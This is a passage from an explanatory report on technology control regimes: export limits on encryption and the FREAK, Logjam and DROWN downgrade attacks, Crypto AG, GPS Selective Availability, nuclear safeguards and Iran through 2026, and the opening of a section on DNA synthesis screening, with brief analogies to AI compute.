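No fixed limit on key length could keep messages secure as computing costs fell. If computers double in speed for the same price every 18 months, roughly the pace of the time, each extra bit protects a message for another 18 months. A 56-bit key, with 16 more bits than a 40-bit key, then protects it for 24 years longer. An attacker can also speed up the search by buying more machines, because each one can check its own share of the keys. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 workstations to find a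 40-bit key in three and a half hours. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. The NSA's advantage over a student or a criminal was mostly money, and breaking a key of a given length kept getting cheaper. Anyone who recorded a message could also wait for cheaper computers before trying to read it.

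In 1996 Lotus tried to satisfy both its foreign customers and the NSA. The foreign edition of its Notes program used 64-bit keys but attached 24 bits of the key to each message in a form that only the NSA could decrypt. The NSA had to search only 2^40 keys to read a message, about 17 million times fewer than the 2^64 anyone else had to search. Lotus announced the design publicly, but Swedish officials and politicians who used Notes apparently learned of it from a newspaper the following year.

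### How the export limits ended

When President Clinton transferred export controls on civilian encryption to the Commerce Department in November 1996, the White House (1996) acknowledged that many people used encryption to protect their privacy and that the market mattered to American business. It kept the controls because criminal groups could use the products to endanger Americans. For the next two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they submitted plans for key recovery.

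The administration dropped that condition in September 1998 (White House, *Administration Updates Encryption Policy*, 1998) and also allowed stronger products for some industries. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation had broken a 56-bit key two months earlier, so the new general limit was already out of date. The usual standard for online commerce was already 128 bits, and in August 1999 a presidential advisory committee recommended allowing that length in mass-market products.

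A month later the government went further and, under the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (1999), let companies export encryption of any key length to private customers without a licence, once officials had reviewed the product. Companies could also export retail products to foreign governments, but other products for governments still required a licence. The main exception was seven countries that Washington listed as sponsors of terrorism. The detailed rules of January 2000 also allowed the export of most publicly available source code.

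Officials disagreed about whether this was a defeat. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, said his department had written the first draft of the new policy. It operated more computer networks than anyone else and needed strong encryption to protect them. The old rules also varied by country, industry and key length, and Hamre thought this complexity led to dangerous mistakes. Attorney General Janet Reno admitted that more criminals and terrorists would now use encryption. The *New York Times*, by contrast, reported that the White House had overruled the Justice Department, the FBI and the intelligence agencies.

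Hamre had reasons to present a retreat as a plan. A bill to remove most of the controls had 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, well over half its members. He objected to it mainly because it would have ended two requirements that the new policy kept: review before export, and reports afterwards on where stronger products had gone. Both would be useful to an agency that hoped to exploit mistakes in commercial software. Giving up limits on key length to keep these requirements looks sensible for a department that expected to lose in Congress.

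Foreign competition had also made the limits less useful. Kehl and colleagues cite a June 1999 survey that found more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries, comparable in quality to American ones. A 1998 forecast estimated that the controls would cost the US economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. That range is wide, and the institute that produced the forecast was arguing against the controls. The intelligence gains are still secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the limits were worth even $35 billion. The limits probably did keep strong encryption out of many ordinary products abroad for several years, which was what the NSA most wanted.

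### FREAK and Logjam

The weak versions remained available after the policy ended. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers first use a protocol called TLS to agree on an encryption method. In the 1990s, the protocol's designers included export-grade methods so that American and foreign software could communicate. Almost nobody needed these methods after 2000, but many website operators never switched them off.

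In March 2015 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues at Inria, a French research institute, announced FREAK, an attack on the leftover methods. An attacker who controls part of the network between a browser and a website changes the browser's request for ordinary RSA encryption into a request for export-grade RSA. The website replies with a 512-bit RSA key. (RSA keys have to be much longer than the keys in the table above because there are faster ways to break them than trying every value.) The browser should reject the weak key because it did not ask for one, but bugs made Safari, Internet Explorer and several other browsers accept it. The attacker could then break the key for about $100, as Threatpost (2016) reported, and read or change the traffic.

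Two months later Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) announced Logjam, an attack on the Diffie–Hellman method of agreeing on a secret key. In this method both sides calculate with a shared prime number, which export-grade software limited to 512 bits. Most of the work of breaking such an exchange depends only on the prime. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) reports that two primes accounted for 92% of the vulnerable popular sites. The researchers spent a week of computing on each prime, and could then break individual connections in about 70 seconds. Even a browser without bugs was vulnerable, because the flaw was in TLS itself.

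*DROWN* describes a third attack, which took $440 of rented computing and less than eight hours. The table gives the share of websites or servers that were vulnerable when researchers announced each attack. The figures for FREAK come from Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015).

| Attack | Announced | Million most popular domains | Servers that browsers trust | All secure web servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
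| FREAK | March 2015 | 9.6% | 36.7% | 26.3% |
| Logjam | May 2015 | 8.4% | 3.4% | not given |
| DROWN | March 2016 | not given | 22% | 33% |

These percentages measure exposure, and nobody has shown that criminals used the attacks. David Adrian told Threatpost that probably nobody had used them, though governments may have used FREAK. Site operators repaired the first two flaws quickly once they knew about them. By August 2016 about 1% of servers still accepted export-grade Diffie–Hellman, though 16% remained vulnerable to DROWN.

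Some of the blame belongs to engineers who left obsolete options switched on for fifteen years, but those options existed only because the government had demanded weak keys. Adrian and colleagues point out that these keys were meant to be breakable only by the NSA, and that two decades of better methods and faster computers allowed many others to break them.

### Crypto AG

Foreign buyers could tell from the export limits exactly how weak American products were, but Crypto AG's customers had no such warning. The company, founded by the Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020 Greg Miller of the *Washington Post*, working with the German broadcaster ZDF, reported that the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million.

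Miller relied on internal histories from the two agencies, which had an interest in making the operation look good. The CIA's history called it "the intelligence coup of the century". But later in 2020, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed the agencies' secret ownership.

The NSA helped design the machines. Customers chose their own keys, and the encrypted text looked random, but the encryption method produced hidden patterns that made messages easier to decrypt for anyone who knew about them. Measuring the key length would not have revealed this weakness. The company sold secure models to some friendly governments and weakened ones to most other customers.

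Governments paid for Crypto AG's machines, which exposed their secrets. American officials read Iranian messages during the hostage crisis that began in 1979, and they gave Britain information from Argentine messages during the Falklands War of 1982. In the 1980s, roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto AG's machines. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, so the operation worked best against governments that trusted a neutral Swiss supplier.

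The company's staff also took risks they did not know about. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a salesman who did not know the machines were rigged, and held him for nine months until the company paid $1 million. Several countries suspended their contracts when he spoke publicly about his suspicions, but Iran resumed buying almost immediately. The BND, worried about exposure, sold its share in 1993 to the CIA, which kept the company until 2018.

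The secret weakening of Crypto AG's machines lasted almost half a century, while the 40-bit export limit ran into serious problems within a few years. Customers who believed their machines were secure had no reason to look for another supplier, and few foreign ministries had experts who could find a flaw designed by the NSA. Secrecy also prevented political opposition. American software firms lobbied against export limits because they were losing sales, whereas Crypto AG's owners were making money from selling the weakened machines.

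However, a hidden weakness can provoke a stronger reaction when exposed than an open limit does. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* describes Bullrun, a later NSA programme that used hidden weaknesses and hacking to defeat encryption. By 2006 the programme had given the agency access to the communications of three foreign airlines and another country's nuclear department. After Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013, Apple and Google strengthened the encryption in their products, which made investigations harder for the FBI too.

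### Selective Availability

The US government could control GPS much more easily than encryption, because it owned every satellite. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time. A receiver calculates its distance from a satellite by measuring how long the signal took to arrive, and with four satellites it can work out where it is and correct its own clock. Radio waves travel about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so if a satellite's clock is off by 100 billionths of a second, the receiver's distance estimate is off by about 30 metres.

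In 1990 the military began to introduce such errors deliberately, under a policy called Selective Availability. The civilian signal was more accurate than its designers had expected, and officials feared that enemies would use it to guide weapons. *Selective Availability*, by the navigation test equipment maker Spirent, explains that the satellites' clocks wandered in a way that looked random. Military receivers could remove the error. The armed forces also had an encrypted signal, which the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) calls the Precise Positioning Service.

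With Selective Availability on, civilians could expect a position within 100 metres of the true one. The US government's *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability* predicted that switching it off would reduce the error to 20 metres. The actual improvement was larger. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* reports that one receiver had a horizontal error of 2.8 metres in the first few hours after the switch-off.

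The policy caused trouble for the military almost immediately. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, American forces did not have enough military receivers, so they bought thousands of civilian ones. These receivers used the signal that Selective Availability degraded, so the government turned Selective Availability off that month and did not restore it until July 1991.

Civilians soon found a way to correct the errors, called differential GPS. An operator puts a receiver at a known position. If a satellite is 20,200,000 metres away but the receiver measures 20,200,040, the operator broadcasts the 40-metre error for that satellite, and other receivers in the area subtract it from their own measurements. This works because the false clock affects all receivers in the area almost equally, and it does not require the military's key.

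The US Coast Guard ran a free network of such stations, which corrected the error that another part of the government had introduced. Its corrections gave positions accurate to between one and three metres, according to the official page *Selective Availability*. The government's *GPS Accuracy* acknowledges that civilians with correction systems can get more accurate positions than the military's basic service provides. An enemy could build similar stations, although a missile would need to receive the corrections by radio and would lose accuracy far from the nearest station. Selective Availability therefore gave some protection against poorly equipped attackers, but it also reduced accuracy for all civilians without a correction receiver, including hikers and fishing crews.

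Clinton ended Selective Availability on 1 May 2000, and GPS accuracy improved worldwide within minutes, without anyone needing a new receiver. The official reason was to serve civilian and commercial users better. The armed forces could accept the change because they were developing ways to deny GPS to an enemy in one region, for example by jamming the civilian signal around a battlefield. Selective Availability could not target a single region because it degraded the signal everywhere.

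The United States promised never to use Selective Availability again, but at first it could have broken the promise by sending a command to the satellites. In September 2007 the government announced that it would buy its next generation of satellites without the feature. This made the promise more credible, because a future president could not restore the errors once the older satellites were out of service. The military still has an encrypted signal that is harder to jam.

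### Galileo and BeiDou

The end of Selective Availability did not reassure governments that depended on GPS, because the United States could still deny them the signal in a war. The European Commission proposed its own system, Galileo, in 1999, and European transport ministers released the main development money in March 2002, almost two years after civilian accuracy had improved. The Commission argued that Europe should not rely on satellites under a foreign military's control. It also wanted European companies to share in a growing market.

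In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, warned European defence ministers that Galileo's signals might interfere with military uses of GPS. The two sides settled the matter in 2004 by adjusting the signals so that either could jam the other's civilian service without disrupting its own military one. Galileo had cost several billion euros by the time it began offering services in December 2016.

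China had more reason to fear the United States, but the best-known stories about GPS denial are unconfirmed. In 1993 the US Navy followed the *Yinhe*, a Chinese cargo ship that Washington wrongly suspected of carrying chemical-weapon ingredients to Iran. According to Chinese accounts, the Americans cut off the ship's GPS. In 2009 the *South China Morning Post* reported a retired officer's claim that China had lost track of missiles it fired near Taiwan in 1996 because of a similar interruption. Selective Availability cannot explain a local loss of signal. If the losses happened, jamming or something else must have caused them, and nobody has published proof of any such cause.

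Chinese leaders could worry about depending on a rival's satellites even without proof. But the engineer Chen Fangyun had proposed a Chinese navigation system in 1983, years before either incident. China launched the first satellite of its BeiDou system in October 2000 and completed worldwide coverage in 2020. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, see similar pressure today on countries that depend on foreign AI models.

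Few governments can afford to replace a satellite network. Britain helped to build Galileo but lost access to its encrypted government service when it left the European Union. In 2018 the British government began planning its own system, estimated to cost £3 billion to £5 billion, but dropped the plan two years later. The same kind of restriction was far easier to escape in encryption, because a company that disliked the 40-bit limit could buy foreign software or download a free program.

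The rival systems have made civilian navigation more accurate as well as more secure. Since 2023 Galileo has broadcast free corrections that can reduce errors to about 20 centimetres on suitable receivers. Most new smartphones combine signals from GPS, Galileo, BeiDou and Russia's GLONASS, so if the United States degraded GPS again, it would mainly hurt people whose receivers use only GPS.

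## Nuclear technology and the bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Unlike a navigation satellite system, an atomic bomb threatens other countries, so a country that builds one gives its neighbours a reason to want one too. Since 1945 governments have tried three ways to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The United States first kept its methods secret, then proposed an international authority to own the dangerous plants, and finally shared civilian technology with countries that accepted inspections. The third approach led to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968, which now has 191 members. Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than experts in the 1960s expected.

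### Fissile material as the control point

The basic physics of the bomb has been public for decades, but the hard part is still obtaining highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Both are fissile, meaning they can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and producing them takes specialised plants. In an essay for Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, calls these materials the limiting factor and suggests that computing power may play the same role in AI.

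About one in 140 atoms of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest are the heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most modern plants do this by turning uranium into a gas and spinning it in centrifuges, where the heavier atoms drift outwards. Each centrifuge separates the two only slightly, so the gas has to pass through many of them. Power reactors typically use uranium with 3% to 5% uranium-235, while weapons programmes usually aim for about 90%.

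The step from reactor fuel to weapons material is smaller than the enrichment percentages suggest. Natural uranium contains about 13,900 other atoms for every 100 atoms of uranium-235. That number falls to about 2,100 at 4.5% enrichment, 67 at 60%, and 11 at 90%. A plant that makes reactor fuel has therefore already removed about 85% of the unwanted atoms, and similar machines can remove the rest.

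Plutonium forms inside reactors when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Reprocessing separates it chemically from the used fuel, behind heavy shielding because the fuel is intensely radioactive. Some countries put the plutonium back into power reactors, so a reprocessing plant can also have a peaceful explanation.

### The American monopoly

In August 1946 President Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act. It gave a new civilian commission ownership of all fissile material in the United States and of nearly all the plants that could make it. Information about weapons and the production of fissile material became secret by default, no matter who had discovered it. Anyone who passed it on in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

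The Act also ended most cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the wartime bomb. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. American officials also tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. But Soviet geologists found ore at home and in Eastern Europe, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had been passing information to Moscow. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, though an American intelligence report that year had given mid-1953 as the most likely date.

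Spying saved the Soviet Union time, but secrecy would eventually have failed even without spying. The most valuable secret was that a bomb could work, and the United States had revealed that by bombing Hiroshima.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan

Some scientists had wanted international control from the beginning. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt about a nuclear arms race in 1944, before anyone had a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) traces how international control became American policy for a few months in 1946. The State Department formed a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, and David Lilienthal, known for running public power projects. A group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer then drafted a plan.

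The consultants believed that inspectors could not police dangerous plants owned by rival governments, because a government could change a plant's purpose too easily. They wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run every plant that could produce bomb material, leaving safer work to governments and companies. Inspectors would not need to guess anyone's intentions, since any enrichment plant outside the authority's control would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants across several countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would still have plants on theirs and time to respond.

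The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments that no Security Council member could veto, and under his plan the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. A few days later the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban and destroy all nuclear weapons and then work out the controls.

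Each side asked the other to take the first risk. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories to an authority dominated by America's friends, while the United States kept its bombs. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have had to destroy those bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. In July, during the talks, the American navy exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

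Zaidi and Dafoe study the episode for lessons about AI, though they list many ways in which the analogy is poor. They conclude that the plan had more than enough reasons to fail. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and by mid-1946 even the American administration had given up hope. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. A single failure doesn't prove that international ownership is impossible, but this plan had an advantage that nobody has had since, because only one country would have had to disarm.

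### Atoms for Peace and the treaty of 1968

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace" to the United Nations. Nuclear powers would donate fissile material to an international agency, which would distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. Congress loosened the secrecy rules in 1954, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. The shared stockpile stayed small. Instead the United States supplied reactors, fuel and training directly to dozens of countries, and the agency's main security task became checking how countries used such supplies.

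By sharing civilian nuclear technology, the United States hoped to win friends and some influence over programmes that would probably have started anyway, but it also spread skills that a weapons programme needs. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Atomic Assistance* (2012) found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. The help probably explains only part of this pattern, because countries that already wanted a bomb may also have been keener to ask for reactors.

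By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread, and they drafted most of the NPT together. It came into force in 1970. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The bargain has three parts:

- Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, and accept IAEA inspections to verify this. The five recognised states promise not to give the weapons to anyone or help others to make them.
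- All members keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help must cooperate in developing it, with particular attention to poorer countries.
- All members promise to negotiate "in good faith" towards ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and towards nuclear disarmament. There is no deadline for disarmament.

A member can leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The extension removed the end date on the non-nuclear members' pledge to forgo nuclear weapons without setting a deadline for the promised disarmament.

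### How safeguards account for material

Safeguards work much like a bank audit. A government declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors compare its records with what they can measure. For each period they calculate

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg of nuclear material, receives 40 and ships 30, it should have 110 kg. If inspectors measure 109 kg, they have to find out whether the missing kilogram is a measurement error, material stuck in the pipes, or theft. They also seal containers, install cameras and take samples that can reveal undeclared work.

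The IAEA measures risk in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. One significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. At a large reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error could make the books wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Cameras and seals can only partly compensate for this error.

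A larger problem was that inspectors originally looked mainly at what governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN teams discovered that Iraq, an NPT member under inspection, had been running a secret weapons programme. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Joining the protocol is voluntary, and Robichaud counts 140 states in which it is in force.

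### Why nine states and not twenty-five

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. He was drawing on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which expected eight new nuclear states within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of the eight eventually built nuclear weapons, China and Israel within the ten years and India and South Africa later. In 1975, a year after India's first test, the CIA named ten more countries that might build them next.

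| State | First test | Position under the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Recognised nuclear-weapon state |
| Soviet Union, now Russia | 1949 | Recognised nuclear-weapon state |
| Britain | 1952 | Recognised nuclear-weapon state |
| France | 1960 | Recognised, joined in 1992 |
| China | 1964 | Recognised, joined in 1992 |
| Israel | None confirmed; had a bomb by 1967 | Never joined |
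| India | 1974 | Never joined |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | Joined in 1985, announced withdrawal in 2003 |

South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1989, before joining the treaty. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil in return for economic help and promises about their security.

The treaty's long membership list is weak evidence that it kept the number of nuclear-armed states low, because countries that did not want a bomb had the least reason to refuse to sign. Argentina and Brazil, for example, had ended their nuclear rivalry and set up joint inspections before they joined in the 1990s. The treaty probably helped less directly, by letting a government that gave up the bomb see that its neighbours had done the same.

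Alliances explain some of the most important cases of countries not building nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and the Soviet Union kept its Eastern European allies from building them. But Britain and France built their own even though they were also American allies.

American pressure was sometimes decisive. South Korea agreed to buy a reprocessing plant from France in the 1970s, but dropped the deal after the United States threatened the two countries' whole security relationship. The United States also forced Taiwan to end its weapons work. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller (2014) points out that countries easily deterred by the threat of sanctions never incur them, so famous failures such as North Korea are a biased sample. Pressure also depends on the United States' other goals. In the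 1980s it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and largely tolerated Pakistan's progress towards a bomb.

Cost cannot be the main barrier to acquiring nuclear weapons, since Pakistan and North Korea both built them. Pakistan's Zulfikar Ali Bhutto said his people would eat grass or leaves if necessary to get a bomb. Richer countries preferred to spend the money on other things. Sweden worked on a bomb for years, until its generals realised how much of their conventional equipment it would displace.

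Robichaud thinks most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages of the bomb and decided against it. This is persuasive, because about two dozen countries have kept some of the capability needed to make a bomb without building one. Japan, for example, has enough material, since it owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Europe. But treaties, alliances and threats also changed that balance of advantages and disadvantages. These measures had time to work because fissile material is difficult to make, so a secret programme usually takes years, which gives outsiders a chance to find it. Kennedy's forecast may have been wrong partly because people believed it and acted to prevent it.

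### India, the Khan network and North Korea

India's nuclear test in May 1974 used plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and the United States had supplied its heavy water. India called the device a "peaceful nuclear explosive". India had never signed the NPT, so the test did not break the treaty, but it showed how easily civilian help could lead to a bomb. In response, the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on common rules for sensitive sales. In 2008 the group made an exception that let India buy civilian technology while keeping its weapons. Countries that had given up the bomb to get that technology could reasonably question whether the bargain had benefited them.

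Abdul Qadeer Khan evaded export controls on nuclear technology. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch firm connected with a European enrichment company and took centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers home to Pakistan. From the late 1980s he and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Export controls worked best on whole machines, so the network ordered parts from ordinary workshops in several countries and hid their purpose. In October 2003 American and European officials intercepted a ship carrying Malaysian-made centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its programme that December. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

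The Khan network weakened the control point but did not remove it. Its customers still had to enrich uranium, and Libya paid a great deal for equipment it never got working.

A country can build up civilian nuclear technology and skills as a member of the treaty and then leave with them, as North Korea did. In 1992, IAEA inspectors found from samples that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, suspended it a day before it took effect, and froze its plutonium production under a 1994 deal with the United States. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment as well. North Korea withdrew in January 2003, claiming that only one day of its old notice remained, and tested a bomb in 2006.

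### Iran and the use of force

Iran joined the NPT at the start and has always said its programme is peaceful. In 2002 an opposition group revealed a secret enrichment site at Natanz, built with the help of Khan's designs. Under a 2015 agreement Iran limited enrichment to 3.67% and accepted close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and Iran then gradually exceeded the limits. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and reached 60% enrichment that year.

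Iran had enriched uranium to 60%, which is more than any civilian power reactor needs. But the NPT sets no upper limit on enrichment, so the legal case against Iran concerned undeclared material and activities. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-nation board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over several undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. In March, Tulsi Gabbard, the American intelligence director, had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

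According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the attacks began, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. The estimated stockpile contained at most 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The IAEA judges that the attacks affected seven facilities that had held nuclear material. Iran suspended cooperation, and the agency can no longer say how much enriched uranium the country has or where it all is.

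The IAEA (2025) told its board that November that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites. But on 20 November, when the board passed another resolution against Iran, Iran ended the arrangement that allowed these inspections. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and started a longer war. A preliminary peace deal followed in June, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). The two sides disagreed almost at once about inspections. The IAEA's head expected inspectors to visit the enrichment sites under that deal, but Tehran would allow visits only after a final deal, as Scripps News reported in *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026).

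On 9 September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, for the first time in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany had proposed the resolution. Their joint statement, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), argued that the agency's statute required the report and that the board had put it off for over a year without getting any more cooperation. Iran's foreign ministry replied that the attacks had caused the alleged breach, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks explain the loss of access since June 2025, but not the undeclared sites, which the board had already been asking about for six years.

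In November Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while Trump was threatening further attacks (The New Indian Express, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). Inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian fuel, since June. Radio Farda (2026), an American-funded Persian broadcaster, reported that the agency believes more than 200 kg of the highly enriched uranium survived, in tunnels at Isfahan and at Natanz.

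Iran was still a member of the treaty in late November 2026. Tserkovny (2026) reported in the Russian magazine *Profil* that bills to leave it were before Iran's parliament but had not passed. Members of the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, have also called for a rethink, according to *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026) from the state broadcaster Press TV.

The bombing damaged Iran's ability to enrich more uranium, but it also caused inspectors to lose track of the uranium Iran already had. Whether the bombing was worthwhile depends on what Iran does with the surviving stock. There is some reason for pessimism, because Iraq began a larger and more secret weapons programme after Israel destroyed one of its reactors in 1981. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) argues that the attack turned a half-hearted effort into a determined one.

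Other governments can also compare what happened to different countries. Libya gave up its programme, and a NATO air campaign helped rebels overthrow its ruler in 2011. Ukraine gave up the weapons on its soil, and Russia invaded it. North Korea built a bomb, and nobody has attacked it. These cases are weaker evidence than they seem that a bomb prevents attack, because Ukraine never had full control of its missiles and North Korea could also devastate Seoul with ordinary artillery. But a government that feels threatened may conclude that it should get a bomb quickly and secretly.

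### The 2026 review conference and the promise to disarm

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed document. The 2015 and 2022 conferences had also failed, and Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that three had never failed in a row before.

The immediate obstacle to agreement was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the American delegation insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw that there was no agreement and never put the text to a decision. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues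 that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes, since one such dispute can block everything else.

The members' disagreement about disarmament is older and would have remained even without Iran. The nuclear-weapon states can point to a large reduction in the world's warheads, from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,200 in January 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Each of these states now blames the others for the lack of further progress. The United States criticises China's build-up, while China says the country with the largest arsenal should not shift its responsibility onto others. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

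Countries without nuclear weapons say that they have kept a permanent promise in return for one that the nuclear powers keep postponing. Considerable evidence supports their complaint. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, even while arguing with each other, worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists provisions that were removed or weakened, including pledges not to use nuclear weapons first, criticism of countries that were expanding their arsenals, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned the nuclear powers that they were wrong to expect other countries to keep their promises regardless.

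Members also disagree about civilian technology. Many countries have benefited from reactors and nuclear medicine, but suppliers are reluctant to sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment. Their reluctance makes sense for safety, since these plants can also produce material for weapons. But it lets the countries that already have such plants decide who else can have them, and leaves buyers dependent on foreign fuel.

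India's Jaswant Singh called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. The description fits the treaty's main rule, which permanently divides countries by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Enforcement is also unequal, because the five recognised nuclear powers have permanent seats on the Security Council and can veto action against themselves or their friends. Israel, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT, has bombed facilities in three countries that did join. War also harms people who have no say in nuclear policy. Iran's representative told the 2026 conference that 168 students had died in their classrooms on the first day of that year's attacks.

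Some countries have given up waiting for the nuclear powers to disarm. In 2017 they negotiated a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which came into force in 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it. The treaty's first review conference agreed on a joint declaration, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

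## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on plutonium and enriched uranium because both are very hard to make. Biology has no ingredient as scarce. Public databases contain the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses, and universities teach the methods for studying and altering them. But most laboratories still buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which make it to the sequence a customer orders. Many of these companies check what an order contains and who placed it, and refuse it if either raises concerns. In 2011 an American advisory board also tried to restrict knowledge, with much less success.

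### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, wanted to know whether it could start a pandemic. Each produced a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. They sent their results to *Science* and *Nature*.

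In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked both journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board had no power to enforce its request, but the editors were willing to consider it if the government found a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them, for example to watch for similar mutations in wild viruses.

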